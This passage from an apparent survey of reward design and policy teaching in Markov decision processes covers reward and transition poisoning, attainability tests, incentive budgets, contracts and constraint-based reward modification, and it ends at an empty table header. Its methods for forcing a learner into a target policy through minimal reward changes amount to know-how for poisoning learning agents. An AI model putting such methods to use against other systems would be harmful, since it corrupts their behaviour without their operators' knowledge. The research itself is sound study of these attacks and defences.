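Rakhsha and colleagues simulated a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and they varied the reward in the remaining state from −5 to 5 across experiments. The target policy was to go right in every state. They also used a nine-state navigation world and let the teacher change transitions as well as rewards. Changing both often required a much smaller total change than changing only one. In both worlds, the required change grew with the margin, which they varied from 0 to 1.

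Changing transitions lowers a rival's value by making it more likely to lead to low-value states. The size of this effect depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. Rakhsha and colleagues gave reward changes a weight of 3 and transition changes a weight of 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. With these settings, shifting probability from one next state to another is more efficient than cutting the reward when the states' values differ by more than about 0.67. If every state and action has the same reward, changing the transitions cannot make one policy better than another. In the chain, a teacher who could change only the transitions could not achieve a margin above 0.75.

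Changing transitions also makes the problem harder to solve. The occupancies become unknowns, and the constraints multiply them by the unknown transition probabilities, so the program is no longer convex. It becomes convex again if the teacher leaves alone the rewards and transitions of the target actions, because each rival can then be treated separately. Rakhsha and colleagues found, however, that this restriction made the intervention much more expensive. They report these solution times for chains of different lengths:

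| What the teacher may change | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, rival actions only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |

The times in the last two rows are for a heuristic search that may miss the cheapest solution.

### When the target is out of reach

The guarantee that a teacher can induce any target policy through rewards depends on the teacher's ability to set the reward of each state-action pair independently. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues redirected a simulated vehicle whose controller models its losses as a quadratic function of position, speed and force, so they could induce only policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

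*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit in linear Markov decision processes. Each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries. The reward is φ(s, a)·θ for some weight vector θ, and transitions are also linear in φ(s, a). What a learner finds out about one action therefore affects its estimates for others with similar features.

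Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study a learner that plays T episodes of fixed length. It is a no-regret learner, which means that its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero as T grows. They count a target as attainable if the teacher can get every no-regret learner to follow it in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with changes to the learner's rewards whose sum grows more slowly than T.

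The test is a convex program that looks for new weights θ′, chosen separately for each step of the episode:

maximise ε, subject to

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every rival action a,

φ(s, π†(s))·θ′ = φ(s, π†(s))·θ,

‖θ′‖ ≤ √d.

The first two conditions apply only in states that the target policy visits. The second keeps the target's own rewards unchanged, and the third limits the size of the weights. The target is attainable at low total cost if and only if the largest possible ε is positive.

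If the largest ε is positive, the teacher changes the rewards only when the learner departs from the target. A no-regret learner departs less and less often, so the average cost per episode falls to zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that when the largest ε is negative, at least one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, can't be taught the target at low cost. When it is exactly zero, their argument covers only reward changes of the kind the program allows.

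A target fails the test, for example, if episodes last one step and the target action's features lie halfway between those of two other actions. Its reward is then always the average of theirs, so no weights can make it better than both.

The second example has one feature, equal to 0.5 for the target action and 1 for its only rival. If the weight θ is 0.6, the target's reward is 0.3 and the rival's is 0.6. As long as the target's reward stays at 0.3, the weight must stay at 0.6, so the rival remains better. Cutting only the rival's reward would not work for long, because the learner fits a single weight to both actions and its many observations of the target would pull the estimate back up. The teacher could set the weight to −0.2, making the reward −0.1 for the target and −0.2 for the rival. The learner would then choose the target, but the teacher would have to change the target's reward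 by 0.4 in every episode. Failing the test therefore rules out teaching with a small total change to the rewards, but not necessarily teaching in which that total keeps growing.

When each state-action pair has its own feature, the teacher can cut the rivals' rewards independently, and only a limit on the size of the changes can prevent it from forcing the target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to a set of permitted actions in each state, for cases where the teacher cannot force the exact target. The extension works only if all the permitted policies visit the same states. Otherwise the teacher has to test the policies one by one.

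They also used a neural network to learn approximately linear descriptions of three simulated control tasks, Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, and tried the test on these descriptions. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the target was to make a two-legged robot run backwards. Because training is random, different runs on the same task produced some descriptions that passed the test and others that failed. The experiments used 100 descriptions of each kind and up to 20,000 episodes. Depending on the task, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted success, and teaching failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted failure.

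The theorem assumes an exactly linear world and a number of episodes that grows without limit, so the remaining 7% to 12% don't contradict it. But they do mean that failing the test on a learned description doesn't prove a target is out of reach. The test's result also depends on how the learner represents the task, since the same task could pass with one description and fail with another.

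## Maximising the teacher's value within an incentive budget

If even the smallest incentives that would induce a target policy exceed the teacher's budget, the linear program for that target shows that the teacher can't induce it, but doesn't identify a policy to aim for instead. In the value-based problem that Zhang and Parkes pose, the teacher looks for the most valuable policy it can induce within its budget. This problem is much harder because the policy is also an unknown.

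### What each budget buys

An illustrative version of the walk home has three plans and no discounting. The child visits each square only once, so he can collect its payment only once. If two plans are worth the same to him, he picks the one his parents prefer.

| Plan | Worth to the child | Worth to the parents | Smallest payment that secures it | Parents' value net of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
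| Stay at the park | 10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Park, then home | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Straight home | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

With no payment, the child stays at the park. A payment of 2 at home raises "park, then home" to 10, which ties with staying, so he comes home. The same payment raises "straight home" only to 7. Whatever the parents pay at home adds the same amount to both plans that end there, so "park, then home" stays 3 ahead.

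To bring the child straight home, the parents have to pay on a square that only the direct route crosses. A payment of 5 there raises the value of that plan to 10 and doesn't change the others. The parents could also split the payment, with 2 at home and 3 on the direct route, but the total can't fall below 5, because that is what the child gives up by not staying at the park.

Parents with a budget of 3 therefore get "park, then home", which is worth 3 to them, and have 1 left over. With a budget of 5 they get "straight home", which is worth 4. Any budget from 2 up to just under 5 produces "park, then home", so a small increase often has no effect.

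The larger budget also leads the parents to spend 3 more for a gain of 1. If they subtracted what they pay, "park, then home" would be worth 1 and "straight home" −1, no better than leaving the child at the park, so they would choose "park, then home" even with a budget of 5. A cap treats all spending below it as free, which suits a schoolteacher whose gold stars have no other use but not parents who pay in cash.

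### The knapsack proof

In Zhang and Parkes's general problem, the teacher attaches payments to states, subject to an overall budget and a maximum for each payment. The parents can compare all three plans, but a problem with many states has far too many policies to compare this way. Zhang and Parkes prove that the general problem is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem, in which each of n items has a weight cᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most C.

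The proof turns any knapsack problem into a teaching problem. The learner comes to the items one after another and either takes or leaves each one. The world has two states per item, one for taking it and one for leaving it, plus a start state and a final state. In the state for taking item i, the learner's reward is −cᵢ/γⁱ and the teacher's is vᵢ/γⁱ. All other rewards are zero. The learner reaches that state after i steps, so both rewards are discounted by γⁱ, and taking the item adds −cᵢ to the learner's total discounted reward and vᵢ to the teacher's.

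Without incentives, the learner takes no items. An incentive of cᵢ/γⁱ is just enough to make it take item i, and uses cᵢ of the budget. A teacher with a budget of C must therefore find the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most C. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so the general teaching problem is NP-hard too.

The problem is difficult because a partial payment achieves nothing. Suppose one item has a weight of 3 and a value of 5, two others each have a weight of 2 and a value of 3, and the budget is 4. The first item offers the most value per unit of weight, but a teacher who pays for it has only 1 left, which isn't enough for either of the others. Paying for the two lighter items gives a total value of 6. The teacher therefore can't decide about one item without considering what else the money could buy. A teacher with a fixed target only has to add up the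 weights of the items it lists.

### The mixed integer program

Zhang and Parkes solve the problem with a mixed integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, a variable X(s, a) equals 1 if the learner takes a in s, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of these variables is 1 in each state, so together they define a policy.

The program has to work out what this policy is worth to the learner, what it is worth to the teacher, and how much the learner collects in payments. The teacher's value in a state is the Q value, under the teacher's own rewards, of whichever action the learner takes:

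V_G(s) = Σ Q_G(s, a) · X(s, a), summing over the actions a.

This equation multiplies one unknown by another, so it isn't linear. Zhang and Parkes replace it with two linear inequalities for each action, using a large constant M:

Q_G(s, a) − M(1 − X(s, a)) ≤ V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)).

If X(s, a) is 1, the terms with M vanish and V_G(s) must equal Q_G(s, a). If X(s, a) is 0, the bounds are too far apart to exclude anything. The program handles the payments the same way.

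The learner's own values must also satisfy V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action. Since V(s) must equal the Q value of the action with X(s, a) = 1, that action must have the highest Q value in the state. The program can therefore assign the learner only a policy that the learner would choose once the payments are in place.

If the teacher fixes a target policy, every X is known, and the remaining conditions form a linear program. In principle, the teacher could solve one linear program per policy and keep the best policy within budget, but 20 states with five actions each give 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion.

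Solvers avoid most of this work by letting the binary variables take fractional values at first. This gives an upper limit on what a group of policies could achieve, and the solver discards the group if the limit is below the value of the best policy it has found. A large M weakens these limits, because even a slightly fractional X then loosens the inequalities a lot. Zhang and Parkes therefore make M as small as they safely can. It still contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 3.3 for the child, whose discount factor is 0.7, but 100 for a learner with a discount factor of 0.99.

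The program also assumes that the learner breaks ties in the teacher's favour. Zhang and Parkes can remove this assumption by adding a small margin. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* instead assumes that the learner picks the tied option that is worst for the teacher. Under that rule, a payment of exactly 2 would leave the child at the park, so his parents would have to pay slightly more.

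### The child's walk home

Zhang and Parkes tested the program on the four-by-four grid. They drew the parents' reward for the park between −1.5 and −0.5 and their reward for home between 2 and 4. They set the budget so that the parents could teach the child to visit the park and then come home, but could rarely teach him to come straight home.

With the simplified rewards used earlier, the child loses 0.908 by coming home through the park and 1.398 by coming straight home. Any budget between these amounts is enough for the first plan but not for the second.

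The parents need to pay him both on the road and at home to bring him straight home. One of the cheapest solutions is to pay 0.70 on the square below the school and 7.72 at home. The road payment keeps him out of the park by making up for the park's reward on the way, and the home payment is just large enough to keep him from lingering on the road. Their discounted values are 0.49 and 0.908, for a total of 1.398.

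On a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV with 2 GB of memory, Zhang and Parkes solved problems with 16 states in about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states in four to seven minutes, so each additional state roughly doubled the time. If that trend continued, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more states in the same time. Rakhsha and colleagues took less than a second to force a fixed target in a 100-state chain, though they used a different measure of cost and a later computer.

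The time also depended on how easy the best policy was to find. Zhang and Parkes tried grids where all road squares had the same reward, where the road rewards varied, and where every reward was random. In the fully random grids, the best policy was often to head for a square near the start that the teacher valued highly. All these times are for a teacher who already knows the learner's rewards.

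### Subtracting the payments

A teacher who wants to account for the payment Δ can maximise G − Δ instead of the reward G. Zhang and Parkes point out that the same program can solve this version and that it is still NP-hard when there is a budget. To prove hardness, they raise the teacher's reward for item i from vᵢ to vᵢ + cᵢ, so that the teacher is left with vᵢ after paying. This argument fails without a budget, because the teacher would pay for every item. They left open how hard the problem is in that case.

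The answer is simple if the teacher can pay for actions instead of states. Let V* and Q* be the learner's best values without any payments. The smallest payment that makes the learner willing to take action a in state s is

τ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

Since each payment is only just enough, the learner's value in every state stays at V*, and the payment for one action doesn't depend on the payments for the others. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses this to let the teacher, there called the principal, plan as though she chose the actions herself and paid τ for each one. Writing out Q* gives her effective reward:

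G(s, a) − τ(s, a) = G(s, a) + R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V*(s′) − V*(s).

The last two terms are a potential-based shaping reward with V* as the potential. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the principal should choose the policy with the highest combined value to herself and the learner. She can find it by ordinary planning, without binary variables. In the example with three plans, the combined values are 9, 11 and 9, so the best choice is "park, then home". The problem becomes hard again when she has a budget, because she must choose among worthwhile payments.

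### Trees and deterministic worlds

In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) keep the budget and look for environments in which a principal can quickly come close to the best policy. The learner acts for a fixed number of steps H without discounting, and the principal attaches bonuses to actions. The budget limits the total bonuses she offers, including those the learner never collects.

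This rule can make the same budget much tighter. Suppose the learner enters one of ten rooms at random, and in each room it needs a bonus of 1 to do what the principal wants. To change its behaviour in every room, she must offer 10 in total, although she expects to pay only 1. A budget of 1 would therefore cover all ten rooms under Zhang and Parkes's rule, but only one room under this rule. The problem is again NP-hard, because each room can represent an item in a knapsack problem.

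The first method, STAR, applies to trees, in which only one path leads to each state, although chance may decide which branch the learner follows. STAR starts at the ends of the branches and works back. For each state, and for each amount of money from zero to the full budget in steps of ε, it computes the most the principal can get from there on. It tries every action, sets aside the bonus τ for that action, and finds the best way to divide the remaining money among the possible next states. Because τ depends only on the learner's original values, STAR doesn't need to recalculate it when the bonuses further along change.

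STAR guarantees the principal at least as much value as the best use of her budget B, but she may have to spend up to B + ε|S|, where |S| is the number of states. If she chooses ε to limit the overspend to a fraction α, the bound on the running time grows with (|S|/α)³, so halving the permitted overspend multiplies the bound by eight.

STAR no longer works if several paths can lead to the same state, because it might assign that state a different budget for each path. A second method, DFAR, allows paths to merge but requires every action to have a deterministic outcome. Each policy then follows a single path, which the principal can induce within the budget B if the path's value to the learner is at most B below that of the learner's best path.

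DFAR also works backwards. For each state, it records pairs of values, one for the learner and one for the principal, and drops a pair if another is better for one of them and no worse for the other. In the example with three plans, the pairs are (10, −1), (8, 3) and (5, 4), and DFAR keeps all three. A plan worth 7 to the child and 2 to the parents would be dropped, because "park, then home" is better for both. With a budget of 3, the plan must be worth at least 7 to the child, so DFAR selects (8, 3).

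The number of pairs can grow exponentially, so DFAR rounds the rewards to multiples of ε. If they are already multiples of ε, the solution is exact. Otherwise, for a problem with H steps, the principal may need a budget of B + Hε, and her value may be up to Hε below the best achievable with B. With five steps and an ε of 0.01, the extra budget and the lost value are each at most 0.05. The problem is NP-hard in general, even in deterministic worlds, but DFAR's running time grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, so the hard cases are those that need very fine distinctions between rewards.

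Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random worlds, each with five layers of ten states and ten actions in every state. The worlds were small enough that every path could be checked. On average, the principal's value was above the guaranteed minimum at every level of rounding, and the rounding mattered less as the budget grew. They drew the principal's rewards independently of the learner's, so the two had unrelated interests. The experiment doesn't show how much a budget helps the principal when their interests conflict, as they do over the park.

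Both methods assume that the learner breaks ties in the principal's favour. In worlds where the learner can't return to an earlier state, the principal can remove the need for this assumption by adding a tiny bonus to each action she wants. Each bonus must be larger than all the later ones combined, so that the learner never gains by giving one up to collect later ones. The bonuses' total can be as small as she likes. Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider a learner that will give up a small amount of its own value to help the principal, and they modify both methods to stay within the original budget. Banihashem and colleagues' slightly suboptimal learner, by contrast, doesn't favour the teacher.

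Neither method covers worlds that combine chance with merging paths, such as Rakhsha and colleagues' navigation world.

### Payments that depend on the past

A payment at home can change the child's preferred route if it depends on how he got there. In the example with three plans, the parents could offer 5 at home on condition that he hasn't been to the park. "Straight home" would then be worth 10 to him, and "park, then home" would still be worth 8. With this condition, the parents don't need to find a square that only the direct route crosses, but they have to pay just as much, because the child still gives up 5 by not staying at the park.

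Basing payments on past events can save the principal money when she can't see the learner's actions. Economists usually study this case with contracts that pay for outcomes. In the classical model, which *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes, the budget caps the payment for each outcome instead of the total. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) extends such contracts to a learner that acts over many steps and plans ahead. In that paper, the principal maximises her own reward minus the payments.

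They prove the advantage with an example that amounts to two jobs in a row. The first costs the learner 0.25 and brings the principal 1. In the second, full effort costs the learner 0.5 and always produces a result worth 2 to her. A half-hearted attempt costs 0.125 and produces that result only half the time. She sees the result but not the effort, so her payment p for success must satisfy

p − 0.5 ≥ p/2 − 0.125,

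which means that p must be at least 0.75. The learner is then 0.25 better off than if it had done nothing, and she can't avoid leaving it this surplus if she wants full effort.

If the principal's payments do not depend on the past, she must also pay 0.25 for the first job, which leaves her with (1 − 0.25) + (2 − 0.75) = 2. If they can depend on the past, she pays nothing for the first job and pays 0.75 for the second only if the learner did the first. The learner accepts a loss of 0.25 on the first job to get a surplus of 0.25 on the second, and the principal ends up with 3 − 0.75 = 2.25.

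The plan works only if she commits to it in advance. If the learner skips the first job, she must withhold the second contract, even though offering it would still earn her 1.25. A learner that expects her to offer it anyway will skip the first job. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also study contracts for a learner that acts over time. As Bollini and colleagues explain, both look for solutions in which the principal's offer is the best one for her in every state. This rules out threats like withholding the second contract, so payments that don't depend on the past are sufficient.

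Allowing payments to depend on the past also makes a nearly optimal plan easier to compute, although it greatly increases the number of possible plans. Bollini and colleagues prove that finding the best payments that ignore the past is NP-hard, and so is getting within a certain constant factor of the best. When payments may depend on the past, the principal needs to remember only the current state and a promise, which is the value the learner still expects to receive if it follows her recommendations.

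At each step, the algorithm chooses an action to recommend, a contract, and a new promise for each possible next state. The expected payment minus the cost of the action, plus the expected new promise, must equal the old promise. No other action may give the learner more than the recommended one. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and rounds the promises to a grid.

Because of the rounding, the learner may still gain up to ε by disobeying. To correct this, Bollini and colleagues replace each payment p with (1 − √ε)p + √ε·r, where r is the principal's reward for the outcome. The learner now bears a share √ε of any loss it causes the principal. Since disobeying would otherwise gain the learner at most ε, it is worthwhile only if the principal loses at most √ε. Over H steps, the principal loses at most (H + 1)√ε compared with the best possible plan.

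The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε, but it can still be long. With ten steps and no payment above 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.00008, and the grid then contains about 48 million promises for each state and step. These figures come from the worst-case guarantee, and a coarser grid might work well on a particular problem.

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, allow both the principal and the learner to act and to have private information. Like DFAR, their algorithm works backwards with pairs of values, one for each side. It gets within ε of the best plan in time polynomial in 1/ε, provided that both sides find out at the end of each step what has happened. If only the principal finds out, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder.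 If the principal has to learn the transition probabilities over T episodes, her total shortfall grows roughly with T^(2/3), so cutting the average shortfall per episode to a tenth would take about a thousand times as many episodes.

A learner may also be wrong about where its actions lead. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who calculates her value with the true transition probabilities while the learner plans with its own. A learner that underestimates its chance of reaching a paid outcome will demand a larger payment, and the principal will have to pay it more often than the learner expects. If the child in the example thought he had only an even chance of receiving the payment at home, his parents would have to offer 4 instead of 2, and a budget of 3 would no longer be enough to get him home.

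## Forbidding actions and accepting any policy that remains

The budget problem requires parents to put a value on every outcome. Parents who can't do this can still forbid the actions that lead into the park and accept anything else the child does. Finding the smallest change that achieves this is much harder than finding one that makes the child follow a policy chosen in advance.

### Cost, score and the learner's choice

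Banihashem and colleagues study a learner that plans in advance from a description of its world. The teacher supplies the description and may replace the original reward function R with a changed one, R̂. The learner then follows some deterministic policy whose score under R̂ is within ε of the best, and the teacher can't predict which. The teacher therefore chooses R̂ to

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖₂ − λ · (the lowest score under R of any policy in OPT(R̂, ε)),

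subject to every policy in OPT(R̂, ε) being admissible.

The first term is the modification cost. The weight λ is the extra modification cost the teacher would accept for one more unit of score. The learner plans with the changed rewards, but the teacher judges the result by the original ones, because they still describe the task. If λ is zero, the teacher looks only for the smallest change that prevents the forbidden actions.

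The teacher can only count on the lowest score among the policies the learner might choose, so it can be worth changing the rewards more to narrow that choice. Suppose a learner in a single state gets 10 for a forbidden action a, and 9.9 and 9.6 for two allowed actions, b and c. With a margin of 1, the smallest change that rules out a lowers its reward to 9.45 and raises b's to 10.45, a change of size 0.778. But c is still within 1 of b, so the learner might choose it, and the teacher can count on a score of only 9.6. Lowering c's reward slightly as well increases the size of the change to 0.787 and guarantees a score of 9.9. This is the better choice for any λ above about 0.03.

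In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues had already looked for rewards whose optimal policy belongs to a set of targets. They wanted rewards that speed up learning and are sparse enough for people to interpret, whereas the goal for Banihashem's teacher is to stay close to the original rewards.

The teacher can always succeed if at least one admissible policy exists. It can set the reward to t for each action that this policy takes in the states it visits, and to zero for every other action. The policy's score is then t. An inadmissible policy takes a forbidden action in at least one state it visits and receives zero reward there, so its score is lower than t by at least t times the occupancy of that state. A large enough t makes this gap exceed ε. However, this method may change the rewards far more than necessary, and the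 difficulty is finding a small change.

### Why more acceptable policies make the problem harder

The teacher can't choose the best correction for each state separately, because a change to one reward may affect the learner's choices in many other states. The best correction in one state therefore depends on which changes the teacher makes elsewhere. As in the budget problem, the number of possible targets grows exponentially with the number of states, but that alone doesn't make the problem hard. Ordinary planning also involves exponentially many policies, and a planner can still work backwards and choose the best action in each state separately.

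For each admissible policy, the reward functions that make it beat every inadmissible policy by ε form a convex set, since each comparison is a linear inequality. The teacher can choose from the union of these sets, but the union is usually not convex, so a method that improves the rewards step by step can get stuck at a local optimum.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a rough approximation is hard to find. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish worlds in which the smallest sufficient change is at most ξ from worlds in which it is larger than

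ξ · √((|S| · |A|)^(1 − p)).

An algorithm that always came within this factor of the smallest change could tell the two kinds of world apart, so no efficient algorithm can always come that close unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. As p approaches zero, the factor approaches the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For 1,000 states with ten actions each, that square root is 100, and the factor is about 63 when p is 0.1. The theorem holds for any fixed positive margin and any fixed discount factor above zero, even when λ is zero. It applies to the worst cases as worlds grow, so a particular world may still be easy.

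This is a stronger result than the knapsack proof for budgets, which rules out an efficient exact solution but is compatible with good approximations.

The proof uses a covering problem. In one example, the learner enters one of six rooms at random and prefers a forbidden exit in each. The allowed exits lead to halls, each adjoining three of the rooms. A bonus of 1 in a hall is just enough to make the learner use that hall from all three rooms. If two halls together adjoin all six rooms, the teacher can correct the learner's choice in every room by adding 1 to the reward in each of those halls, a change with Euclidean norm √2.

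An extra room stops the teacher from adding a bonus in a third hall when no two are enough. Its forbidden exit leads to a hall chosen at random, so each bonus makes that exit more attractive, and the learner takes it once the bonuses total much more than 2. The teacher then has to change rewards in the rooms. The proof gives each room many identical copies, all leading to the same halls, so the teacher must repeat the change in every copy, at a cost that grows with the square root of the number of copies.

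Checking whether two halls are enough for six rooms is easy, but with 3k rooms and many halls, deciding whether choosing k halls can cover every room is NP-complete. A teacher with a fixed target avoids this problem because the target already specifies which exit the learner should use in each room.

### Choosing one policy and forcing it

Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with a surrogate, in which the teacher chooses an admissible policy π together with the changed rewards. The teacher should

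minimise ‖R̂ − R‖₂ − λ · ρ(π),

subject to every policy in OPT(R̂, ε) agreeing with π in the states that π visits.

Once the teacher has chosen π, this is exact teaching, and the learner has no more freedom than if the teacher had named π from the start. The teacher uses the range of acceptable policies only to find a target that is easy to force and scores well.

After the cut to the park's reward described earlier, the child has 16 equally short routes home that avoid the park. All of them satisfy the original problem, but the surrogate requires one route to beat the other 15 by the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the parents choose the route down the left side of the grid and along the bottom. They can meet this requirement by cutting the reward for turning right too early on the first three squares by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 respectively. These cuts raise the modification cost from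 2.200 to 2.202.

Any solution to the surrogate also satisfies the original problem's constraint. If the teacher solves the surrogate exactly, the resulting value of the original objective is worse than the best possible by at most

(ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|),

where μ_min is the smallest nonzero occupancy that any deterministic policy gives to any state.

The proof starts with the best rewards for the original problem and a policy that is optimal under them. It then lowers the reward of every other action by ε/μ_min in each state that the policy visits. Any policy that behaves differently takes at least one of these other actions in a state it occupies for at least μ_min of its discounted time, so it loses at least ε. The proof lowers at most |S| · |A| rewards, so together these changes add no more than the bound to the L2 cost.

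The bound can be very loose. In the child's grid, the longest route home that never repeats a square passes through 15 of the 16 squares. Home then has an occupancy of 0.3 × 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.002, the smallest possible. With a margin of 0.01, 17 states (including the final state) and five actions per state, the bound is 45. After the park cut, singling out one route adds only 0.002. The bound is proportional to the margin ε, so it becomes useful when ε is small enough.

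The surrogate is still NP-hard to approximate, because the teacher has to search the same exponentially large set of policies. But it lets the teacher estimate the cost of any one candidate policy with a convex program. Rakhsha and colleagues' program for a fixed target assumes that every policy visits every state, so Banihashem and colleagues need a more general version.

In their version, the target action's Q value must exceed each rival action's in every state that the target visits. The required gap is ε divided by the lowest occupancy the state could have if the learner took the rival action there and followed the target in all the other states that the target visits. In unvisited states, the program models the learner as doing whatever is best for it under the changed rewards.

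Because of this assumption, the program excludes the earlier bonus of 0.25 for waiting at school. Under that bonus, going to the park outscored the target, although no neighbouring policy did. Any rewards the program allows force the target, and their cost exceeds the minimum by at most the L2 norm of the required gaps.

The threshold rule solves the surrogate directly when actions don't affect transitions, because the policy that is easiest to force also has the best score. If actions do affect transitions, the best-scoring policy may be hard to force.

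### Bounds from scores and Q values

Before searching, the teacher can estimate how good the surrogate's best solution could be. Banihashem and colleagues define that solution's relative value Φ as the modification cost plus λ times the score the learner loses relative to its original optimal policy π*. They bound Φ in terms of two gaps.

The score gap Δ_ρ is the difference between the score of π* and that of the best admissible policy, both under the original rewards. It gives

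(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · Δ_ρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min) · Δ_ρ + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|).

The Q gap Δ_Q measures the learner's largest sacrifice in any one state. For an admissible policy, the sacrifice in a state is the difference between the learner's best original Q value there and the Q value of the policy's action. Δ_Q is the smallest value that any admissible policy can achieve for its largest sacrifice in a visited state. It gives

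(λ · μ_min + (1 − γ)/2) · Δ_Q ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|) · Δ_Q + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S| · |A|).

The upper bounds come from a simple way to force a policy. For each action the policy takes, the teacher raises the reward by the learner's sacrifice in that state, which is the smallest increase that makes the learner willing to take the action. The teacher then lowers the rewards of rival actions to create the margin. The policy's score gap equals the sum of its sacrifices weighted by occupancy. No weight is below μ_min, so the unweighted sum is at most the score gap divided by μ_min.

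The lower bounds use Ma and colleagues' argument that closing a gap between two Q values requires some reward to change by at least (1 − γ)/2 times that gap. A policy's score gap is a weighted average of its sacrifices, so it can't exceed the largest one, and the same factor therefore also applies to the score gap.

Suppose the parents forbid every action that leads the child into the park or keeps him there, and set λ to 1. Staying in the park scores 0.49 and walking home around it scores 0.07, so the score gap is 0.42. The Q gap is 0.49, because the policy with the smallest worst sacrifice keeps the child waiting at school.

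| Gap used | Size of gap | Lower bound on Φ | Upper bound before the margin term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.42 | 0.48 | 207 |
| Q gap | 0.49 | 0.07 | 2.5 |

With a margin of 0.01, the margin term adds 45 to both upper bounds. A bonus of 0.5 for waiting at school is enough to keep him there, and the 0.5 in modification cost plus 0.49 in lost score gives a total of 0.99. The true Φ is therefore between 0.48 and 0.99. Here the score gap gives the better lower bound and the Q gap gives the better upper bound, because 1/μ_min is nearly 500 while √|S| is about 4.

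The QGREEDY algorithm computes Δ_Q efficiently. In each state, it picks the allowed action with the smallest sacrifice, then finds the state where this sacrifice is largest. It records that sacrifice. To look for policies that avoid the state, it then removes the state and every action that could lead to it, along with any state left without an allowed action. It repeats these steps until it has to remove a possible starting state, then returns the policy from the round with the smallest recorded sacrifice.

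QGREEDY limits the worst single sacrifice but does not account for the score, so it leaves the child standing at school. When λ is 1, waiting is also better for the parents' combined objective than using the park cut to get him home. The park cut totals 2.62, compared with 0.99 for the school bonus, and becomes the better of the two only when λ exceeds about 24.

### Constrain-and-Optimize

The two gaps lead to two natural targets, the policy with the best score and the policy whose worst sacrifice is smallest. Banihashem and colleagues designed a local search called Constrain-and-Optimize to find a target that balances score and cost better than either of these.

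The search begins with the admissible policy that has the highest original score, which ordinary planning can find once the forbidden actions are removed. It estimates the cost of forcing this policy, subtracts λ times the policy's score, and keeps the result as the value to beat.

The search then examines the states that the policy visits, starting with the one where the learner makes the largest sacrifice, because forcing the action there is likely to require a large intervention. It temporarily forbids the policy's current action in that state and finds the best-scoring policy that remains. If forcing this policy gives a lower combined value, the search adopts it, keeps the new prohibition, and starts again with the states that the new policy visits. Otherwise, it lifts the prohibition and tries the next state. It stops when no state offers an improvement.

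The extra prohibitions serve only to explore alternatives. The teacher objects to these actions only because they may be hard to induce. Replanning after each prohibition allows the rest of the policy to change too, so banning a single turn can send the learner to a different destination.

Each time the search adopts a new policy, it permanently removes at least one action in one state, so it must eventually end. In a world with 24 states and four actions in each, it can adopt a new policy at most 96 times and has at most 24 states to try each time. It therefore needs at most about 2,300 cost estimates, and usually far fewer.

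By these estimates, the result can't be worse than forcing the best-scoring admissible policy, since the search starts there and accepts only improvements. It may still miss the best solution, because reaching it could require first accepting a worse policy, and because the search never restores an action it has dropped. The hardness theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient search can always avoid large errors.

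### Cliff, hacked action and grass

Banihashem and colleagues tested the search in three small navigation worlds, with a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.1 and a λ of 1. In each world the learner starts at S and heads for a goal. It can move to any neighbouring open square, except in the second world. At the goal, its only action returns it to S.

In the cliff world, some squares lie on the cliff's edge. The teacher isn't sure that the description of the world is accurate there, so it forbids all actions leading to these squares. The goal action gives a reward of 20, and every other action gives −1. Without the prohibition, the learner would take a short path along the edge.

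In the second world, the teacher fears that someone might hack one of the learner's actions after deployment and send the learner to a bad state. The world has three kinds of goal, G1, G2 and G3, with rewards of 50, 10 and 5. The learner can move only left or right, and each move has a reward of −1. When it moves right from the square next to the start, it has a 20% chance of going up instead. The teacher forbids the action leading to G1, even though G1 has the highest reward.

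In the third world, the learner is rewarded for walking on grass, but the teacher wants to protect the grass. The world has a start square, two goals, four grass squares, one mud square and 16 ordinary squares, with blocked squares between them. The reward is 50 for goal actions, 10 for actions on grass, −2 for actions in mud and −1 for all others. Actions that lead onto the grass are forbidden.

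The table gives the modification cost minus the score for four different target policies, so lower values are better.

| World | Original optimal policy (forbidden) | Best-scoring admissible policy | QGREEDY | Constrain-and-Optimize |
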